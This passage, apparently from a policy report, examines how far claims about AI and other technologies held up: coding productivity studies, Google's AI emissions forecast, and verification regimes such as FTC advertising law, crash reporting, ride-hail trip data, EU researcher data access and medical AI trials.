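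METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI helped them. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their employers, depending on the question's wording. This may be because people use AI for tasks that would once have taken too long to be worth doing, such as making an unnecessarily elaborate chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

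By November METR had a study design that didn't require anyone to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that a change of model can make a large difference on the same task, but it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

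### Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure measures only the quantity of code. According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), AI was already writing most of the company's code in late 2025.

AI's share of the code doesn't measure productivity. An engineer who dictated every line to Claude would raise the share to 100% without finishing anything sooner. The eightfold increase in code per engineer is more informative, but eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as much useful work.

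To work out how much more useful work the extra code implies, Kwa used a standard equation from economics:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half, and AI doesn't help with the other half of the work, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The gain is less than eightfold because extra code is worth less when researchers have no more time to decide what to build or to interpret the results.

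Even Kwa's estimate of 2.8 holds only if the new code is as good as the old. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

METR, an outside team, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research directly. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D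 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so the estimate does not directly measure what engineers produce. A doubling is a very large effect, but it is much smaller than the eightfold rise in code.

None of these figures measures a benefit to the public. Anthropic writes code largely to build and run AI models, and the number of lines of code doesn't show whether better models make people healthier or richer.

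### What reached customers at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence from 2026 on whether extra code turns into extra software. The two Harvard economists obtained records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026. The economists compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

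After firms adopted AI coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The economists Chen and Stratton also counted completed work items, which a firm records once the code is in use. The number of completed items rose so little that the change could have been due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. As far as the economists could tell, the items hadn't become larger or harder either.

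Much of the extra code was held up in review. Colleagues took longer to check it, left more comments and sent a larger share back for changes. These delays offset some of the time saved in writing the code.

The comparison is reliable only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. It also averages over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used the tools, so heavy users may have gained more. Finished software is still a much better measure of social benefit than lines of code. If everyone in American computing and mathematical jobs produced 12% more, the extra output would be worth about $56 billion a year at 2021 wages, or roughly 0.24% of GDP. That sum is substantial, but it is an upper limit, and the public would benefit only through better or cheaper software.

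### How long a result lasts

GitHub's claim that Copilot helps developers code up to 55% faster was **partly met**. Using Cui and colleagues' estimate, the realised ratio is about 0.4 (21 ÷ 56) if both figures are reductions in time, or about 0.2 (26 ÷ 126) if both are increases in output. Independent evidence also points to a real but small gain. When firms in Chen and Stratton's data adopted assistants like Copilot, saved code changes rose by 9%, while pull requests rose by only 5%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

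METR's finding of a 19% slowdown refuted the idea that AI speeds up programming everywhere. It did not refute the original experiment, because METR studied different tools, harder tasks and people who knew their code very well. Anyone who cites the finding in late 2026 as evidence about current tools repeats GitHub's mistake from 2024, when the company advertised a general gain based on one exercise from 2022.

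The evidence that the slowdown has ended is good but not conclusive. The ten returning developers were slower with AI in the first trial and faster with it in the second, but their pay and choice of tasks had changed along with the models, and the two trials' margins of error overlap. METR's November pilot gives clearer evidence because only the model differed between the groups, but it covered a single task.

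Findings about people and organisations may remain true for longer than findings about a particular model. Programmers misjudged their own speed in 2022 and again in 2025, in opposite directions, so surveys of users are a poor substitute for trials of any tool. The backlog of code awaiting review is harder to predict. Better models could write code that needs less checking, or so much code that reviewers fall further behind, and Chen and Stratton's data end before Fable 5 could have had either effect.

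## AI and the promise of lower emissions

Nobody can check Google's main forecast about AI and the climate until 2030. In November 2023, shortly before that year's UN climate summit, two Google executives announced in *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023) that AI "has the potential to help mitigate 5-10%" of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits in a year. They took the figure from a report of the same title by Google and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Google had commissioned the report, according to BCG's *How AI Can Speedup Climate Action*.

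### From BCG's clients to the whole world

The report's authors, Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*, cited a 2021 BCG article for the figure. In that article, Degot, Duranton and colleagues, in *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can cut emissions by 5% to 10%. They then applied those percentages to all the world's emissions, about 53 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) a year, counting other greenhouse gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide:

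0.05 × 53 = 2.65 gigatonnes; 0.10 × 53 = 5.3 gigatonnes

Degot and colleagues didn't state how many clients they meant, how anyone had measured the savings or when the world might achieve them. The two clients they described each cut emissions by less than 5%. A steelmaker achieved a 3% cut, but it had already improved its operations, and BCG expected larger cuts from the rest of the industry. A "major European oil and gas company" cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. That implies total emissions of about 360,000 tonnes, so the percentage is probably for one site.

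Even if the typical client did save 5 to 10%, clients are not representative of emitters worldwide. Companies that hire consultants to cut emissions with AI tend to be large and have plenty of data, unlike cattle farmers or households with gas boilers. If AI achieved the steelmaker's 3% saving at organisations responsible for 40% of global emissions, it would save 0.03 × 0.4 × 53 = 0.64 gigatonnes, or 1.2% of the global total.

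The claim became stronger as it spread. In 2022 BCG described a cut of 5% to 10% in "an organization's carbon footprint" and gave the gigatonne figure only as the result "if scaled globally", as quoted in SwissCognitive's *The Power of A.I. to Help Mitigate and Manage Climate Change* (2022). Dannouni and colleagues added the 2030 date. They stated the condition that all organisations "fully embrace AI", and defined AI broadly enough to include advanced statistics. A month later, Google's sustainability chief and BCG's chair wrote in Fortune (2023) that "research shows" AI could achieve the cut, and a Google marketing page shortened the range to "up to 10%". Like RAND's $81 billion for health records, the figure was a potential saving, and nobody had estimated how likely it was.

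### A review of 154 claims

In 2023, energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the figure back to BCG's clients. For *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), he searched eight sources for claims that some use of AI reduces emissions: four from Microsoft, one from Google, an academic paper, and two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. He found 154 claims. The strongest evidence cited was a published academic paper for 26% of them, a corporate publication for 29%, and news media, institutions or unpublished papers for 8%. Another 36% cited no evidence.

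The other 74% of claims cited no published academic paper, but that doesn't make them false, so a headline that calls them "unproven" misreads this result. For example, the IEA wrote that AI had cut the cruise operator Carnival's fuel use by 5%, and cited a maritime website with no named authors. That is a poor source, but Carnival knows how much fuel it buys, and the figure may well be right. The 36% with no source are a more serious problem, because readers can't check them.

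Joshi did not test the models behind the gigatonne estimates. He reasonably argued that weak examples cast doubt on models that rely on them. But he also concluded that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis", which a count of citations can't establish. He acknowledged that many of the examples included measured real-world reductions.

Seven environmental organisations commissioned the review, according to Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026), though Joshi's report describes six. Beyond Fossil Fuels campaigns to end coal power in Europe by 2030 and gas power by 2035, and the Green Web Foundation wants an internet free of fossil fuels by 2030. Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth U.S. campaign against corporate polluters, Climate Action Against Disinformation fights false claims about the climate, and the Green Screen Coalition links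 climate and digital-rights groups. Their sponsorship calls for the same caution as Google's. However, Joshi published his full list of claims, so anyone can check how he classified them, while readers can't check BCG's client results.

### Which kind of AI saves emissions

The review is most persuasive about the kind of AI involved. Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind power or interpret satellite images. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft paper. One was GitHub's claim that Copilot makes programmers up to 55% faster, which Microsoft presented as a way to help people who work on sustainability. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

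Generative AI, however, uses most of the electricity. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

Adding together the emissions effects of the two kinds of AI can therefore mislead. Suppose traditional AI prevents 100 million tonnes of emissions and causes 5 million, while chatbots cause 50 million and prevent none. AI as a whole saves 45 million tonnes, but this is not an argument for the chatbots, because the saving would be 95 million without them. David Rolnick, who co-founded the nonprofit Climate Change AI, made the same point about helpful and energy-hungry AI: "We can have the former without the latter".

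Joshi's division between traditional and generative AI is a little too neat. He counted a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI, and eight sources from 2025 or earlier can't show that generative AI will never save much. Generative tools also vary in how much energy they use. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, the queries would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. Making video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

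### The case for large savings

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that wide adoption of existing AI uses in sectors such as industry, transport and buildings could prevent 1.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and three to four times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit. Better control of heating and air conditioning, for example, can save around 10% of the energy they use.

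The IEA strongly qualified this estimate. It said there was "currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Savings could also disappear through rebound effects, in which people do more of something because it has become cheaper or easier, such as travelling by self-driving car instead of by train. The IEA's later update estimated that well-documented uses could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

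In *Green and intelligent*, the academic researchers Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) produced a larger estimate than the BCG–Google study, which they criticised for lacking peer review, not fully disclosing its methods and coming from a company that sells AI. They modelled how quickly people would adopt low-carbon products with and without AI, depending on price, appeal and ease of access. They estimated that by 2035 AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 gigatonnes of emissions a year in three sectors alone, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 gigatonnes of emissions from data centres.

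| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Saving (gigatonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and Google | 2030 | All emissions | 2.6 to 5.3 |
| Microsoft and PwC | 2030 | Farming, energy, transport and water | 1 to 2.5 |
| IEA | 2035 | Existing uses in energy-consuming sectors | 1.4 |
| Stern and colleagues | 2035 | Power, meat and dairy, light road vehicles | 3.2 to 5.4 |

At the top of Stern and colleagues' range, 3.0 of the 5.4 gigatonnes would come from AI making meat and dairy substitutes tasty and cheap enough to take 27 to 50% of the market, instead of 8 to 14%. Another 1.8 would come from getting more electricity out of solar and wind farms. About 0.4 would come from shared travel, assuming that AI will fill more seats and reduce driving. Uber's chief executive made a similar forecast in 2015, but ride-hailing then added traffic in San Francisco. The model leaves out rebound effects,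 and the data behind it are not public.

Stern and colleagues' paper is more careful than BCG's one sentence about clients, but it too is an estimate of potential. Some team members work for Systemiq, a consultancy. Stern had written a guest essay for Google's website, *Green and intelligent* (2024), although this doesn't show that Google paid for the paper.

The evidence for specific uses is firmer. Matias and Brandt reported that pilots on test flights made 54% fewer contrails, the white trails that add to aviation's warming effect, when they used AI forecasts to avoid them. The steelmaker BCG cited cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 230,000 tonnes a year. Even *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine*, which campaigners against AI's energy use wrote for Tech Policy Press, describes the efficiency gains from older systems as "genuine—if modest". These results show that AI can reduce emissions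 in some settings, though most of the figures come from companies with a stake in them.

### Google's savings and Google's emissions

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) estimated that nine of the company's products, including Nest thermostats and fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, helped others cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. The 2024 figure was 26 million tonnes but covered only five products, so part of the increase may come from counting more of them. One of the additions is Waymo, whose robotaxis could increase total driving.

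The main difficulty is estimating what emissions would have been without the technology. Google estimated that rooftop solar panels installed in 2024 with help from its mapping tool would prevent 6 million tonnes of emissions over their lifetime. Joshi points out that this total includes panels people would have installed anyway. If the tool was responsible for one installation in ten, it would prevent 0.6 million tonnes. Google told the Guardian that its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process", according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a repost of the newspaper's report.

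Google's own emissions rose by 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has reported, mainly because of manufacturing AI hardware, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity use rose by 37%. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, put Google's increase at 16% and also reported a strong rise at Amazon. Google had aimed to halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, but ESG Dive reported that they were 81% above the 2019 level. To reach the target, Google would have to cut its emissions by 72% in five years.

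Google describes the 41 million tonnes as roughly three times its own emissions, which implies that it emits about 14 million. That total gives Google credit for the clean energy it buys. A review letter published by Google (2026) lists emissions from its purchased energy as 2.8 million tonnes with that credit and 15.1 million when calculated from the local grids that supply it. Using the local-grid figure, Google's total would be about 26 million tonnes, and the claimed savings would be about one and a half times its emissions.

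The 5–10% forecast is about global emissions, so none of this refutes it. Even 5% of global emissions, or 2.65 gigatonnes, is about 190 times what Google reports emitting. The 41 million tonnes also give the forecast little support, since they are about 1.5% of those 2.65 gigatonnes.

### What would settle the forecast

The forecast is **not yet testable**, but it looks unlikely to come true. It began with an undocumented impression of BCG's clients, it requires every organisation to embrace AI by 2030, and the IEA's estimate for 2035 is only about half of the forecast's lower end. In the IEA's more recent survey, energy companies still named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI.

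The world's total emissions in 2030 won't settle the matter, because recessions, energy prices and climate policy will all affect them. Researchers would instead have to agree on which uses count as AI and add up their effects:

net saving = sum over all uses of (emissions covered × share of them where AI is in use × cut caused by AI) − emissions from AI itself − rebound

Suppose one use of AI could apply to 2,000 million tonnes of emissions, reaches 30% of them and cuts those by 10%. It would save 60 million tonnes gross, and the world would need about 44 uses of that size for gross savings to reach even the 5%.

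Outsiders could measure most of these terms by 2030. Surveys can show how many factories, buildings and vehicle fleets use a given tool. Randomised trials can show how much it saves. An airline could choose at random which flights receive contrail forecasts, and Google could withhold fuel-efficient routes from a random sample of drivers. A factory could switch its AI controls on and off in alternate weeks. AI companies would also have to disclose how much electricity they use for AI. Joshi found that Google, Microsoft and Meta don't. Rebound would remain the hardest term to estimate.

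Researchers should report the saving per user separately from the global total, because a forecast could be right about one and wrong about the other. If AI typically cut emissions by 5 to 10% where organisations used it, but was applied to only a tenth of the world's emissions, BCG would have been right about its clients. The global saving, however, would be 0.5 to 1%, a tenth of what Google forecast, before counting AI's own emissions.

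## Rules that made companies prove their claims

Checking Google's emissions forecast would require data that AI companies don't publish, and many of the earlier claims were hard to check for the same reason. Some laws solve this problem. A verification regime is a rule or arrangement that lets outsiders check a company's claim or requires the company to prove it. Outside AI development, the main ones are advertising law, mandatory reporting, researchers' rights to access company data, and trials before wide use.

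### Evidence before the advertisement

In the United States, a company that makes an objective claim about a product must already have a "reasonable basis" for it. The legal reference site MLMLegal traces this duty to a 1972 case against Pfizer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said Pfizer had advertised a sunburn remedy without testing it properly. The FTC dismissed the complaint but kept the principle. The duty therefore began with a claim that was unproved rather than one that had turned out to be false.

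In a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision, the FTC explained how it applies the duty to have evidence before advertising a claim. How much evidence a company needs depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing the claim, and what experts in the field think reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. A company that advertised without evidence has still violated the duty if it gathers evidence later, although the FTC will often drop a case if the claim proves true.

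The FTC can win a case by showing that a company lacked adequate evidence when it made a claim. It doesn't have to measure what the product did, so its job is much easier than an economist's. Uber's 2017 settlement included an order that imposes the same evidence requirement, barring the company from making unsubstantiated claims about drivers' earnings.

In September 2024 the FTC began Operation AI Comply, a series of cases against companies that used AI deceptively or overstated what their AI could do. More than a dozen cases about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities followed in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). The companies targeted included DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which had advertised a tool that could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the tool scored 53% on general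 text in independent testing, because its model had been trained on academic writing. Random guessing would score 50% on an even mix of the two, so by the FTC's figure the tool delivered about 3 of the 48 percentage points above chance that Workado had promised, a realised ratio of 0.06. Like GitHub, Workado had advertised a general result based on a narrow kind of task, though GitHub's tool had passed a real trial.

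The FTC's cases about false advertising have continued under a government that wants lighter regulation of AI. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That case was about what customers might do with the tool, and the false-advertising cases remained in place. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls this a "dual approach". The FTC resolved a case against Growth Cave in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), and one against Air AI in March, according to the trade site Everything-PR.

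The penalties can be very small. Air AI allegedly took millions of dollars from small businesses with false promises about growth and earnings. It agreed to an $18 million judgment, but its operators couldn't afford it, so they will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reported. The FTC also can't easily get money from a company that refuses to settle. In a 2026 case against the advertising firm CMG, the FTC would have needed a final order from its own proceedings and then a second lawsuit in federal court, according to DLA Piper.

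The public also learns less from advertising law than it could. In the 1970s the FTC publicly demanded evidence from whole industries at once. By 1984 it had concluded that these rounds were expensive and achieved little, and it switched to private requests to single companies. The public therefore usually learns what evidence a company had on file only if the FTC brings a case. If there has been no case, outsiders can't tell whether the company had excellent evidence or escaped the FTC's attention.

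The larger gap concerns forecasts. The duty covers objective assertions about the product in the advertisement, so it doesn't apply to a study that a company sends to Congress, such as RAND's on health records. A claim such as "has the potential to help mitigate 5-10%" of emissions is also hard to prove false or unfounded. Fleischaker advises companies that language about plans and goals may carry a different risk from claims in the present tense. That is sound legal advice, but a company that follows it will phrase its boldest claims as forecasts, which outsiders can't check for years. Investors have some protection, because the Securities and Exchange Commission treats false statements about AI as possible fraud against them.

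The National Advertising Division, an advertising industry body whose decisions have no legal force, generally objects to productivity claims based on what users think instead of measured data. That rule would have helped with the coding tools, since the programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed.

### Crash reports without miles

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies that make or run automated vehicles to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The order covers driverless systems like Waymo's and driver assistance like Tesla's Autopilot, with stricter reporting for driverless systems. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency wanted to find safety defects quickly, and the notifications it had received before were limited and inconsistent.

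The order therefore wasn't a response to a failed claim, even though NHTSA had published the faulty 40% figure for Tesla four years earlier. Its biggest weakness is that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, which is needed to test whether they are safer, or even how many vehicles they run. This is partly because the order was meant to help investigators find defects, and for that they need to know what happened in a crash.

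The federal data don't include the miles Cruise's cars drove, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate from the company's 50 possibly reportable crashes. The rate would have been half the human rate in the study if the cars had driven 25 million miles, and twice the human rate if they had driven 6 million.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The description matters most, because IIHS's method depends on reading it.

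Crash counts for driver-assistance systems can even make companies with better monitoring look less safe. Some cars alert the manufacturer as soon as an airbag goes off. Other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. Companies that receive automatic alerts will therefore report more crashes even if their cars are equally safe.

In April 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, effective that June. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. They no longer have to report crashes that cause only minor damage. NHTSA's chief counsel said that companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). IIHS notes that the damage threshold is now closer to the one for human drivers, so researchers will have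 fewer trivial incidents, such as scraped undercarriages, to exclude. But part of the fall in crash counts after June 2025 will come from the new definition of a reportable crash.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. NHTSA has since published reports through mid-May 2026, so companies kept filing after the order was due to expire. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough" for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Adding miles driven by city and month would fix the system's worst flaw at little cost, because robotaxi companies already know where their cars have been.

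### New York's trip records and pay rule

New York City collects the kind of data that NHTSA doesn't. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses ride-hailing companies and can suspend them, so it has leverage that Erhardt lacked when he asked Uber and Lyft for data on San Francisco. In January 2015 the commission suspended five of Uber's bases, the local offices that dispatch its cars, after the company refused to hand over trip records. The companies now report when and roughly where each trip begins and ends, how far it goes and how much the driver is paid. The commission publishes these records without identifying drivers or passengers.

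In 2018 the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used such records to advise the commission on a minimum rate of pay. They estimated that 85% of drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses, the level the city then chose as its standard. The rule took effect in February 2019. For an ordinary car, the original formula was:

minimum pay for a trip = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) ÷ 0.58

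The formula divides by 0.58, the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger (the utilisation rate), so that drivers are also paid for waiting. A driver who carries passengers for 58% of an hour, or 34.8 minutes, gets 34.8 × 0.287 ÷ 0.58 = $17.22 for that hour, plus a mileage payment to cover the car's expenses. A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles pays at least $23. California's Proposition 22, by contrast, doesn't guarantee any pay for waiting time.

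The formula gave companies a reason to keep recorded waiting time low. If drivers spent more time waiting and the utilisation rate fell to 0.50, minimum pay for every trip would rise by 16%. In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Locked-out drivers earn nothing, but their time doesn't count as waiting, so the utilisation rate stays high. The commission could see the problem because it had the records and drivers had complained loudly, and it restricted lockouts in 2025. But a compulsory measure can still mislead if its definition of working time leaves out the time drivers spend locked out.

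The city had the trip records because it had long regulated taxis. Low pay, drivers' protests and several drivers' suicides in 2018 led to the pay rule. Uber's false claim about $90,000 incomes concerned the same drivers, but it was at most a background factor.

### Researchers' access under European law

Researchers who study social media once relied on tools that the companies provided voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* (2026). A company can end voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient or when it wants to save money.

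The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right instead. That right applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered, as a search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

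Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get companies' data. They apply to the company for public data, such as posts anyone can see, and to a national regulator for data that only the company holds. The regulator vets them and then orders the company to supply the data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, decides most of these applications because most of the companies have their European base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, ask for no more than they need, and publish their results free of charge.

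The first route has worked poorly since it took effect in 2023. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reviews work in which researchers describe unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Companies refuse some requests by arguing that the project isn't exclusively about risks within the EU. When they grant access, the data can differ from what ordinary users see, which makes it hard to study what people encountered. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. That shows the right has some force, though the fine came more than two years after the duty began.

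Almost a year after the second route opened on October 29, 2025, researchers had obtained nothing through it. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) describes a lecture on September 16, 2026, in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, said that regulators had not approved any applications. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, mentions a report of one rejection.

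Some of this delay is to be expected, because the procedure is new and a request can involve the researcher, a university, two regulators, an outside expert, a mediator and the company, all doing it for the first time. Other obstacles won't disappear with practice. Researchers have to specify data they have never seen, and companies must describe their data in catalogues that Weller called superficial. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers can't win grants without data, and without grants they can't afford the long application to get it.

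Article 40 would also be poorly suited to checking benefit claims even if it worked smoothly. The research must help people understand "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children, or measures to reduce those risks. The Act arose from concern about such harms, not from failed promises of social benefit. An economist who wanted to test Zuckerberg's claim that half of Free Basics' new users soon paid for the full internet would struggle to describe that as a risk. The companies' own experiments, in which they randomly show different versions of a product to different users, may be the best material for testing benefits. Researchers asked for these too, according to Weller.

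### Trials before wide use

Medical regulators can demand evidence before a product goes on sale. In the United States, they gained this power over devices partly because a company's claim proved wrong. In the early 1970s the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, advertised a pregnancy rate of 1.1%. Later studies found rates several times higher, and the device caused serious infections and some deaths. In 1976 Congress required manufacturers of the riskiest devices to prove them safe and effective.

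Most AI products for medicine don't have to pass that test. A company can usually sell moderate-risk software after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which often requires no trial on patients. European and American regulators had cleared Transpara, a program that looks for breast cancer in X-rays, years before a large trial measured its effect on screening. Swedish researchers ran that trial with public and charitable money, and no regulator had required it.

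The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every image. In the other, AI gave each image a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to guide them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the main results. False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown 44% fewer readings.

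| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is the most important figure, because many of them are tumours that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but it didn't show that AI was better.

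The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may be tumours that would have surfaced later, and treating those early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so treating them would be unnecessary. Only further rounds of screening can show how many there were of each. Even so, a hospital deciding whether to buy the software now has a direct estimate of how screening would perform without it. The trial covered one program in one country, and its result may not apply where a single radiologist reads each image.

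Hospitals had much less evidence when they adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic's software calculated each patient's risk from the hospital record and alerted staff when it was high. Hundreds of hospitals used the software before outsiders had tested it properly. Epic did not need a regulator's permission, because American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions.

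Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis alarm in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the alarm would have caught 843 of these cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). It would have gone off in 6,971 stays, about seven in eight of which did not involve sepsis.

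Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a patient without it 76 to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues measured 63%. Chance would give 50%, so the software did 13 percentage points better than chance, where Epic had claimed 26 to 33, a realised ratio of 0.4 to 0.5. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the software before they use it. Tuning could have improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but changing the threshold can't raise the 63%, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

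Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That year the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published guidance that software giving urgent warnings of conditions such as sepsis should count as a device. A second Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues (2024), tested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The software ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time before they met the criteria for sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy came from data generated after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis and order tests, when a warning is of little use. The revised version needs its own tests, because these findings may not apply to it.

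### What proof costs

The most serious drawback of requiring proof is delay. The Swedish trial began recruiting in April 2021 and reported its main results in January 2026. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers for every 1,000 women, so a country that screens a million women a year and waits for such a trial misses about 1,400 earlier diagnoses each year. Waiting does serious harm if most of those tumours are dangerous but spares many women needless treatment if few are, and nobody could know which was true without the trial.

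A cheaper test could come before a long randomised trial. Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis alarm on existing records, which put no patient at risk. Epic or its customers could have commissioned the same test from outsiders before hundreds of hospitals were using the alarm. A regulator could reasonably ask every company for such a test and reserve long randomised trials for products that pass it and will affect large numbers of people.

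Privacy is also a concern. In 2014 New York's taxi commission released records of 173 million taxi trips with the cab numbers scrambled, and a programmer unscrambled them within hours. Others then matched the records with dated photographs of celebrities getting into cabs to work out where the celebrities had gone. The commission now publishes the zone where a trip began and ended instead of the exact spot. This protects passengers fairly well and still lets researchers study traffic, though not on individual streets. Social media companies raise the same worry about Article 40, and their data can be far more intimate. Weller pointed out, however, that they regularly sell such data.

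Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, at least to publishing simple totals. It did not persuade the judge in the dispute over Tesla's mileage, and Waymo has remained the industry's leader while publishing its own mileage. Secrecy is easier to justify when researchers want to see how a ranking system works, but a regulator can let them study the data in a secure setting without allowing them to remove it.

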